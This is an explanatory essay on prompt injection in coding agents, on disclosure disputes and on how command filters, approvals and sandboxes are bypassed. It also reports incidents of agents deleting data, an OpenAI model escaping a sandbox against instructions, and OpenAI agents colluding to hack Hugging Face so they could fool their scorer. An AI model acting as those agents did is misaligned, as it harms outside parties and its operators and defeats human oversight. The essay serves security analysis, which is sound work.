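Maintainers ask for vulnerability reports so that they can find and fix flaws. A report that only shows a model obeying planted text rarely helps with either, because developers already know that models do this. David C thinks that nobody may ever fully prevent it. Some developers, including Anthropic, warn about prompt injection in their documentation. Anthropic's warning is in the security documentation for Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in automated jobs on GitHub, and the company acknowledges there that attackers can get past the tool's filter for hidden text. The source for this is *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

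The maintainers also can't patch prompt injection the way they would patch a missing password check, where adding the check closes the hole for every attacker. A model trained to refuse one planted instruction may still obey a reworded version, so people could keep reporting the same problem.

Some researchers who attack agents professionally accept this reasoning. At the same conference, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in software for building agents, including LangChain and Google's ADK. Their talk had "Post-Injection Exploitation" in its title, so it started from a model that an attacker had already fooled. *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a blog post about the talk, summarizes their finding as "prompt injection is not the bug" and blames the frameworks.

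### Why critics include it

Those who consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability point to the harm to the user. She asks her agent to summarise her email or fix a bug, as the product is meant to be used, and a stranger gets her keys. Her loss is just as large when there is no known remedy, and security databases regularly list unfixed flaws.

Developers can tell operators to keep untrusted text away from a powerful agent, but some jobs consist of reading it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* points out that Anthropic promotes Claude Code for scanning open-source libraries for vulnerabilities and proposing fixes. That work requires reading code that strangers wrote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that tests of Claude Code and Codex led to the same conclusion, that attackers exploit the access the agent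 needs for its legitimate work.

A developer might answer that the user consented to the risk. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM describe their 2025 attacks on a proprietary assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and suggests repairs. The assistant starts work when a repository's owner puts a special tag on a report. Its developers argued that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent."

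The tests exposed two problems with that claim. First, GitHub displays bug reports as formatted text, but the assistant read the raw version, where an attacker could hide instructions inside a link with no visible words. An owner could read the whole report on her screen and never see the instructions she was supposedly approving. Second, the hidden instructions could lead the assistant to run the attacker's code on its host machine. From there, the researchers could reach storage that held copies of other subscribers' repositories, and one owner's tag can't give consent on behalf of those subscribers.

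These results count against the consent argument more than against OpenClaw's exclusion rule. Eykholt and colleagues also had to get past a faulty list of permitted commands to run their own code, and they reached the storage because the developers had not isolated the container properly. OpenClaw's maintainers would accept a report of such failures, because someone got past a restriction that was meant to stop them.

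### How often planted instructions work

A successful prompt injection would look like a malfunction if models hardly ever obeyed planted text. The more often they obey it, the less we learn from a single success, but the more danger the user is in.

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection against two code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with the models available in May 2025. Both editors could run commands without approval. The researchers wrote 314 instructions based on 70 attacker techniques in a MITRE catalogue. They planted these in rule files, which developers download to teach an agent the conventions of a programming language, and asked the editor to reorganise a project according to the rules. They ran each test once and counted a success when the editor ran a command that at least partly matched the planted instruction. In a sample they checked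 by hand, about 90% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action.

When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 67% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The table compares results across editors and models for one project, written in TypeScript.

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
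| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The rates are high partly because an agent is meant to follow a rule file. They also come from older models that have since been replaced. In more recent tests by Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw resisted most attacks when running GPT-5.5 but none when running Qwen 3.5. The two studies used different attacks and counted results differently, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved. Neither study estimates how often an ordinary user's agent will follow a stranger's instructions.

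The 2025 study offers some support to both sides of the dispute. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues took 20 of the instructions and changed the wording around them. Two versions of the wording worked once or not at all, and two others worked 17 and 19 times. A developer could block the wording in a report while similar wordings still worked, which is consistent with the argument for exclusion.

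The table, however, weakens the claim that developers can do nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 77% of the planted instructions in Cursor and 41% in Copilot. Since both used the same model, the difference probably came from the software around it. Developers may not be able to bring the rate to zero, but they can measure it, lower it and treat a rise in a new version as a fault.

### An OpenClaw advisory that assumes injection

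OpenClaw's maintainers had to apply their own rule to advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, which they published in spring 2026. It concerns the `gateway` tool, which lets an agent change some of the Gateway's settings on its owner's behalf. To keep the model away from the sensitive settings, the developers maintained a list of protected ones by hand.

OpenClaw's developers kept a list of settings that the model was forbidden to change, but they added new settings faster than they extended the list. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a manipulated model could change how commands ran, where the software sent credentials and which of the operator's policies applied, and these changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, mainly for prompts,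 models and the rule that the agent answers in a group only when someone mentions it. The tool now refuses to change any other setting, so new settings are protected by default.

OpenClaw's maintainers rated this flaw high because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was their explicit boundary between the model and the operator. They could have found reasons to close the report. Only the owner can use the tool, OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can change the configuration as a trusted operator, and the attack works only if somebody has already fooled the model.

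The decision is consistent with the exclusion rule. The advisory assumes that injection can succeed and describes a guard that failed to block the actions that followed. The maintainers could repair that guard without making the model more resistant to injection, and anyone can check the repair by trying to change a forbidden setting.

The maintainers' advisory also implies that the agent is not simply a shell for its operator, at least for lasting configuration changes. It classifies the flaw as "missing authorization" in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which makes sense only if the model is a separate party that needs permission. If the agent's commands were its operator's commands, a settings change requested by the model would be the operator's own change, and she would need no protection from it, just as nobody guards a user against her own Bash session.

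The guard covers only one route to those settings. The settings are in an ordinary file in the operator's home folder, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can run commands on the Gateway's machine without asking, so a manipulated model could probably edit the file from the shell. A report of that attack might well fall under the exclusion rule, because the attacker would have bypassed nothing. The IBM researchers, who studied OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026, describe this danger in theory. They consider it "an intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user" rather than a passing bug or an oversight.

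The same change to the same file may therefore be a serious flaw when the model makes it through one tool and intended behaviour when it uses another. The maintainers can reasonably defend this distinction, because an operator who has removed the agent's shell or confined it to a sandbox depends on the guard in the `gateway` tool, and the flaw left that operator exposed. The repair makes much less difference for someone who runs OpenClaw with its default shell access.

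### Attacks on three companies' own pipelines

Elad Meged of Novee Security builds AI agents that search for security weaknesses. In 2026 he attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the GitHub repositories where those companies develop their own products. The agents run there in automated jobs that can start when a member of the public files a bug report, and nobody approves each command. The machine that runs the job also holds secrets, such as a token that can change the repository. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) notes that Meged used the default configurations, so the companies could not blame a careless user.

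Meged needed prompt injection for every attack, but in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he calls it "just the delivery mechanism". He attributes the vulnerabilities to the harness's trust decisions, which the table lists.

| Agent | What the harness treated as safe | What its developers overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first report | Git commands that contained no suspicious characters | One option of an approved command names a program, which Git then runs. |
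| Claude Code, second report | More than 40 commands that only read files | A separate list was meant to keep such commands inside the project folder, but it omitted several of them. |
| Claude Code, third report | About 98 websites, mostly sources of documentation | Anyone can publish files on one of them, Hugging Face, and its public download counts can carry a message. |
| Gemini CLI | Secrets that the harness had removed from the environment of the agent's process | The process that started it still held them, and the agent could read them there. |
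| Gemini CLI | An operator's list of permitted commands | The harness didn't enforce the list when the agent ran a command. |
| Codex | A folder that two runs of the agent shared | The first run read a stranger's bug report and could write a file of instructions, which the second run obeyed while holding a GitHub token. |

Each decision looks defensible on its own. For example, a command that only reads a file does no damage until another part of the system publishes the contents. In the common pattern Witts describes, one component labels something "safe" and a more powerful component later relies on that label. Meged proposes checking again at the point of use.

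Anthropic's first response to Meged followed the same logic as OpenClaw's rule. According to the notes on his talk, the company told him that reading files outside the project folder was outside its current threat model and that it had never intended the folder limit as a security barrier, but that it would be interested if he could get data out. He then combined the file reading with a feature that copies the agent's results into a job's summary page, and the secrets appeared there. Anthropic closed that outlet but did not restrict the file reading, so he only needed another way to get data out, and he found one through Hugging Face.

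Anthropic did treat that last finding as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10, and lists the ability to put untrusted text in front of the model as a condition of the attack. Requests to Hugging Face skipped both the approval prompt and any list of permitted tools the operator had set, so a limit failed whether or not injection alone counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. In GitLab's copy of the advisory, Anthropic thanks Novee and tells users with automatic updates that they already have the fix.

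Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks the payments were right and each fix was sound, but he objects to treating each bypass as a separate bug. In his view, paying and closing the case suggests that the exposure is gone when an attacker can still reach it another way. The file reading supports his view, since Anthropic judged it harmless on its own, but he used it in two successful attacks.

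OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google's April advisory for Gemini CLI, describes two faults and has the maximum severity of 10.0. When the agent ran in automated jobs, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if a stranger had written them. In the mode that skips approval prompts, it also ignored an operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so an operator who had allowed only `echo`, which prints text, had in effect allowed everything. Google's developers write that this could lead to remote code execution "via prompt injection". They fixed both faults and warned that some existing jobs would stop working until their owners adjusted them.

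The two scores are not directly comparable because Google's covers code execution under version 3 of the standard scoring system, while Anthropic's covers only a data leak under version 4. But Google's score assumes an attack that needs no privileges and no action by a user, so the need to fool a model did not lower it. Google had also recommended a strict list of commands for jobs that handle text from strangers, but operators who followed that advice did not get the protection it described.

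OpenAI split its job in two, gave each half its own copy of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. It also added AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Meged's attack had used, to the files that the sandbox protects. Underhill (2026), in a news article also titled *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill adds that other organisations with similar jobs may still be vulnerable, because OpenAI's changes apply only to its own repository.

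Much of this account comes from Meged, who works for a security company, and from people who heard him speak. The published advisories confirm the main points about Google and the Hugging Face leak. The cases support judging a report by which limit failed, since a limit had failed in every report that led to a repair. But a reviewer who applies this rule to one report at a time can correctly decide that an attack crossed no promised boundary and still leave in place a weakness that a later attacker can use.

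### Consent given once

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also rejected a related complaint. Before a coding agent loads a project's settings, it asks the operator whether she trusts the folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* objects that her approval also covers every later change to the folder's files by any contributor. A developer who approved a project in January could download a malicious change in March, ask her agent to fix a test, and give an attacker control of her machine without seeing another prompt. Mindgard reported this to the three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. Mindgard says that the behaviour is documented and that the companies confirmed it was intended.

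This isn't strictly prompt injection, because a settings file can start a program without influencing the model. The companies still attribute what follows to the operator because she agreed once, much as the developers of the IBM-tested assistant relied on the owner's tag. Google's April advisory shows where this reasoning stops applying. Google accepted that its agent should not trust a folder nobody had approved, but it had declined to act on an outdated approval. That distinction follows from what the agent is supposed to ask, but it gives the user little protection, since her approval in January doesn't show whether she would accept the files that arrived in March.

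In the similar dispute over how the Model Context Protocol starts tool servers, both sides could agree on how the attack works and still disagree about who should stop it. A program that starts other programs has to run what it receives, so Anthropic can fairly say that the product that passed on untrusted text should have checked it first. A critic can answer that one check in the shared code would protect many products whose developers forgot to add their own.

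### Three questions in one word

People who argue over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability may be arguing about whether the software has a defect, who should fix the problem, or whether developers must warn the user, and answering one of these questions may not settle the others.

For a vulnerability programme, a defect is a limit that doesn't hold. Prompt injection alone doesn't meet that test when the operator's settings allow the action, so maintainers can reasonably close a report that shows nothing more. A guard that fails is a defect even if the attacker needed injection to reach it, as with OpenClaw's settings tool and Gemini CLI's list of commands. Closing a report doesn't settle whether the product is well designed, and critics can still argue against the defaults without proving again that someone can fool the model.

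Model makers and harness developers still share responsibility for reducing prompt injection, even though the weakness is intrinsic. Model makers can train models to resist more attacks. Harness developers choose the defaults, and the 2025 comparison of Cursor and Copilot suggests that they can reduce the success rate too. Eykholt and colleagues complain that developers often leave security either to the model, by giving it vague instructions, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk. They want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add without being experts in prompt injection. An operator still has to decide whether her agent needs access to her email, because only she knows what she uses the agent for.

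It is easier to show that users need a warning, because developers' argument for closing prompt injection reports depends on everyone knowing that models can be fooled. Security researchers know this, but someone who installs an assistant to sort her email may not. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, suggests that buyers ask whether a vendor documents the issues it declines to call vulnerabilities in a place buyers will see before signing.

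OpenClaw's maintainers and Anthropic both warn about prompt injection, but a general warning has limited use. An operator who had read that Claude Code is open to prompt injection still could not have guessed that her list of permitted tools did not apply to Hugging Face. A more useful warning would describe what a stranger could do under the settings she has just chosen, for example that anyone who emails her may be able to make the agent run commands on her computer.

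## Whether checking commands before they run protects the user

If planted text leads a model to generate a harmful command, the harness can still block it. Most harnesses first compare the command with lists of forbidden and allowed commands. If it matches neither list, the operator or a second model decides whether to run it.

| Check | What it sees | What it can't see | A mistake it prevents |
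|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of commands | The text of the command | What the user asked for, and what a program does once it starts | The agent tries to tidy a folder with a delete command that the operator has forbidden. |
| A second model | In Claude Code, the command, the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions | In Claude Code, the files and web pages the agent has read | An upload to an internal drive fails, so the agent tries to publish the report on a public site. |
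| The operator | The text of the command, plus what she knows about the task | Often the script behind the command, and the text that led the model to request it | The agent is about to change the live database, and she knows it should be using the test copy. |

### A filter and a shell can read the same text differently

Suppose an operator's home folder is `/home/ana`, and she forbids any command that contains that path. Her agent then requests `ls $HOME`, a harmless command that lists files.

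1. The filter searches the command for `/home/ana`. It finds only the characters `$HOME`, so it allows the command.
2. The harness passes the same text to the shell.
3. The shell replaces `$HOME` with `/home/ana` and starts `ls` with that path.
4. `ls` lists the folder the operator wanted to keep off limits.

The filter and the shell both worked as designed. A developer could make the filter replace `$HOME` too, but shells make many other replacements, and the filter would have to reproduce each one exactly. For example, a shell turns `*.txt` into the names of the text files in the folder at that moment.

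A check therefore has to evaluate what the computer will execute, including any script the command starts, such as the one behind `npm test`.

### Eight coding agents compared with Bash

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested how often this kind of mismatch lets forbidden actions through in eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline and Continue, but not Claude Code or Cursor. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified checker and separately ran it in Bash inside an isolated container, recording which programs it started and which files it changed. A checker failed if it allowed a command whose effects broke the policy. The main policy allowed only commands that inspect files.

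Li traced the failures to 17 causes. Some failures occurred because the checker split the text into commands differently from Bash. For example, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe use the same parser, and a fault in it could hide a second command from both checkers, so a rule forbidding that command would have no effect.

Other checkers split the text correctly but didn't account for what a program's options do. Some programs that people use to display text can also write files or start other programs. Li tried 55 such cases. Continue's checker allowed 9, Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47.

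Codex also ran any command that matched one of the operator's allow rules outside its sandbox, even in read-only mode. The sandbox alone prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases, but with the allow rules in place, 39 of the commands got past it. An operator who added a rule to avoid needless prompts could have unknowingly turned off the sandbox, her better protection, for matching commands.

Li then had two recent models operate the agents, and every combination of agent and model produced a forbidden effect. Continue's default settings permitted the action. Li told the models directly to run the commands, so these trials don't show how often planted text would succeed. In a smaller test on OpenCode and Roo Code, Li hid the instructions in a README. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out all nine attacks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out three.

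The study is a preprint by one author, who reported the flaws to the developers on 22 November 2026. It doesn't include their replies. But the problem was already well known. Li counts 171 published advisories about ways around shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them in OpenClaw. The security company Adversa AI found bypasses in 10 of 11 open-source agents, all except Continue, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

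Li's remedy, ShellPlan, interprets the command once, checks the result, and then runs exactly that result without passing it through a shell. The table compares ShellPlan with other checks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, with nobody available to approve a blocked command.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
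|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's filter | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A second model | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

Roo Code's filter stopped few attacks and also interfered with harmless work. ShellPlan did best on security, though Li designed both the tool and the test. ShellPlan completed fewer harmless tasks, partly because four of the ten were designed to require shell features it doesn't support. That limitation also affects real work. In recorded sessions of another coding agent, OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of 108 harmless steps because the agent began every command by changing folder. ShellPlan's guarantees also don't cover programs that run a project's own code, such as `npm`.

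### Lists of forbidden commands

A list of forbidden commands has a more basic weakness, because there are usually many ways to do the same thing. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 such lists from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For seven file operations, including reading, copying and deleting, they checked whether a list that blocked one command for an operation also blocked every other command that could perform it. A model suggested the alternatives, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked.

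Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists of forbidden commands missed at least one command that could perform it. One project had forbidden six common ways of displaying the files where developers often keep passwords, but other standard programs on the same machine could still display them. Less popular programs were more likely to be missing, as were programs with several uses, which developers may have left out because their agents needed them for other work.

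To block every way of reading a file that the model found, an operator would need to add 217 missing commands on average. Even that may be too few, since the model probably didn't think of every alternative. The researchers' search took three hours and cost $25, so an attacker could easily afford a similar one.

These figures are less informative about accidents. Chen and Lin assume that someone who forbids one delete command wants to prevent all deletion, but she may only want to stop a familiar mistake. An agent that makes that mistake will probably use the command she listed, so an incomplete list can still help. But an agent typically tries another approach when a command is blocked, and it may find an unlisted command even without an attacker.

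Lists of allowed commands are a safer starting point, because the harness refuses any command the operator forgot to include, or refers it for approval. They still fail when an allowed program can do more than the operator realises, as in Li's 55 cases.

### Scoring commands for risk

A more careful filter can consider what a command does and which files it touches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, propose one that works as follows:

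1. CARE rewrites the command in a standard form, which removes some simple disguises.
2. It gives the command four scores from 0 to 1, for the type of action, the files involved, any match with known dangerous patterns, and the command's structure.
3. It combines them into a total: 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.
4. It allows a total below 0.15 and blocks a total of 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if there is strong evidence of danger and otherwise asks a model to decide.

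In one example, a command set a script to run when the shell closed. The command scored 0.6 for the type of action and 0 for everything else, which gave a total of 0.18. CARE sent the command to the model, which blocked it.

In the main test, which used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones, CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 0.91% of the safe ones. A stricter setting would catch more dangerous commands but also block many more safe ones. In a version without the model, lowering the bottom threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 76% to 97% and the share of safe commands blocked from 2% to 23%.

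The researchers apply their main result to 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous commands and miss 24. It would also block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If dangerous commands were rarer than one in a hundred, the share of false alarms would be even larger.

CARE did worse on 600 commands that a model had written in response to malicious requests. With no check, 75% of them ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 53%, but its fixed rules alone reduced it to 37%, because CARE's model sometimes allowed commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it a poor judge of them. CARE also examines each command alone, without the user's request, so it can miss harm spread over several steps. Liu and colleagues describe it as "partial risk reduction rather than complete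 containment" and say that sandboxes are still necessary.

### A second model that judges the request

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages as well as the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Leaving these out makes it harder for a hijacked agent or a planted instruction to influence the classifier's decision. If a README leads the agent to send passwords to a stranger's website, the classifier can block the request without access to the README, because the user never asked for it.

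The classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. When the agent tries to cancel a job, for instance, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later. That is reasonable for ordinary code, but some of the sandbox escapes at Pillar Security began with a file the agent was allowed to write.

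In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), which didn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history.

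Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every permission check off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The results for Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. With full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under automatic review, so the review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

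Results also depend heavily on which cases are tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of those actions were file edits that skip the classifier. That figure and Anthropic's 17% come from such different cases that neither is a good estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

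### How carefully people approve commands

Users accept 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that they are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

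Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they see repeatedly.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting her own files. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. In ordinary use, people do examine some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to allow a single action. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe the work and people see fewer of them.

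Users might therefore pay more attention to each permission prompt if they saw fewer of them. Anthropic saw an 84% cut in prompts with its sandbox, which would reduce 50 prompts to eight. None of these studies tested whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Many users have found other ways to avoid prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands, often for programs that can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off, so the practice is common, though Zechner exaggerates in claiming that everybody works that way.

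### Whether approvals were meant to stop attackers

Developers can reply that approvals are meant to catch accidents, not to stop an adversary. OpenClaw's maintainers say roughly this about their prompts, and Anthropic gave Meged a similar answer about Claude Code's folder limit. The reply is fair if users know this before they rely on the check.

A user could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode that the check is meant to stop attackers as well as the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic says it tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and agents that exceed their instructions, but adds that the defence "applies regardless of which threat produced the action", and it lists prompt injection among those threats. The August announcement has a section headed "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk".

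The wording is clearer that some risk remains. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments when it launched. The August announcement also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, but it doesn't repeat the advice about isolation. An update added to the top of the page in October says more simply that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", which would lead someone who read only that sentence to expect too much protection.

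This matters more now that auto mode is the default. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in one healthcare configuration, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). But the sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, so the default setup lacks the isolation that Anthropic recommended at launch.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at the AI Now Institute got Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code under automatic approval in July 2026. The researchers say this result falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. If a company excludes such failures from its vulnerability programme but advertises the classifier that approves commands as a defence against prompt injection, it should publish how often the classifier misses attacks alongside that claim.

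## Harm without an outside attacker

An agent chooses its own commands, so it can delete a database even if nobody has tried to trick it. Developers of an ordinary shell have less reason to plan for mistakes by the shell itself, because it does nothing until somebody types a command or starts a script. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch an agent's mistakes as well as attacks. Some people count such mistakes as a security problem, while others consider them a reliability problem that the operator is responsible for.

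### Security or reliability

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times later blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error". It said someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand.

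There is a good case for this view. By Raymond Chen's test, nobody gained any power they didn't already have, and no patch will prevent every mistake a model could make. The operator also knows things the developer can't, such as which database is live and whether a backup exists. In *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (Caimito Agile Life, 2026), the software consultant Stephan Schwab applies similar reasoning to that year's more alarming incidents. He argues that a model is a file of numbers and can reach a private system only because people have given it a tool, a login and a network route.

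Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but in this case an agent made it. According to the newspaper's account, retold in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), Kiro had the same access as the engineer using it and tried to fix a small bug by deleting and rebuilding the whole environment. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review changes to live systems. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, suggests that a simple permissions error wouldn't have called for such a review. That inference is weak, since companies often add reviews after human errors too.

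A better argument for including accidents is that security engineers try to keep data intact and services running as well as prevent theft. The owner of a deleted database suffers the same loss whatever caused the deletion. Developers don't always separate security problems from bugs. According to Docker, when a user reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had tried to delete everything on his machine, Anthropic labelled the report both "security" and "bug".

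GeekWire said the Kiro dispute raised the question of who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. A threat model doesn't have to answer that question, because a company can hold an engineer responsible for a badly configured access role and still plan for agents that delete things. But the case for calling an accident a security failure depends on whether the agent got past a limit and who suffered the damage.

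### A misunderstood request

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how an agent's command destroyed the live systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. He was using Claude Code to help move another website to Amazon's cloud. The command used Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole set of servers, networks and databases.

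The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. It destroyed the network, the services and a database holding years of course data. It also deleted the recovery snapshots, although Grigorev eventually restored the database.

Tom's Hardware attributes the incident to poor supervision. Claude had advised Grigorev not to put the two sites on shared infrastructure, but he thought separate setups weren't worth the trouble and cost. The reliability view fits this incident well because the agent didn't bypass any barrier, the operator's own platform suffered the loss, and a script with the same wrong information could have done the same damage.

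Misuse is a less convincing explanation when the operator's instructions and setup gave the agent no reason to make the mistake. Docker describes a user who asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent's delete command listed three project folders and then the user's home folder. In another case, the investor Nick Davidov allowed Anthropic's Claude Cowork to delete only temporary Office files from his wife's computer, and it deleted 15 years of family photos. He recovered them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Both accounts come from the users, but if they are accurate, neither user asked for what the agent did. They could have limited the agents' access, but it's harder to say that they misused the product.

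### A correct goal pursued by unauthorised means

In the second kind of case, the agent understands the goal but does something it has no permission to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a first-hand example, involving an OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods and was available to some of the company's staff.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's rules, which require submissions on GitHub. A sandbox blocked it from doing so, and it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox before publishing the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked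 them.

The failure resembles prompt injection, although nobody attacked the model. The contest's organisers wrote their rules for anyone who wanted to take part, and the model put those rules ahead of its operator's instruction. An operator can therefore lose control of her agent because of text written by someone who doesn't know the agent exists.

The incident also meets the strict definition of a vulnerability that OpenClaw's maintainers use, because the agent got past a sandbox. The sandbox fails in the same way whether a malicious README or the contest rules prompted the agent, so it would be odd to count the first case as a security failure and the second as a reliability problem.

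The consequences were mild this time. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. If the model had published a customer's data instead, closing the page would not have contained the leak either.

OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It gives no figure, but it rates everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating is partly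 due to luck.

### Damage to people who never agreed to the risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had not chosen to take that risk, unlike Grigorev, who chose to use an agent, and OpenAI, which chose to test one.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran them in an environment designed to isolate them from the open internet and from one another. In its August technical report, OpenAI says agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an outsider's account at another company and a program belonging to a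 customer of the cloud provider Modal.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also reports that agents joined in even though their recorded reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task.

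Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did so mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't do.

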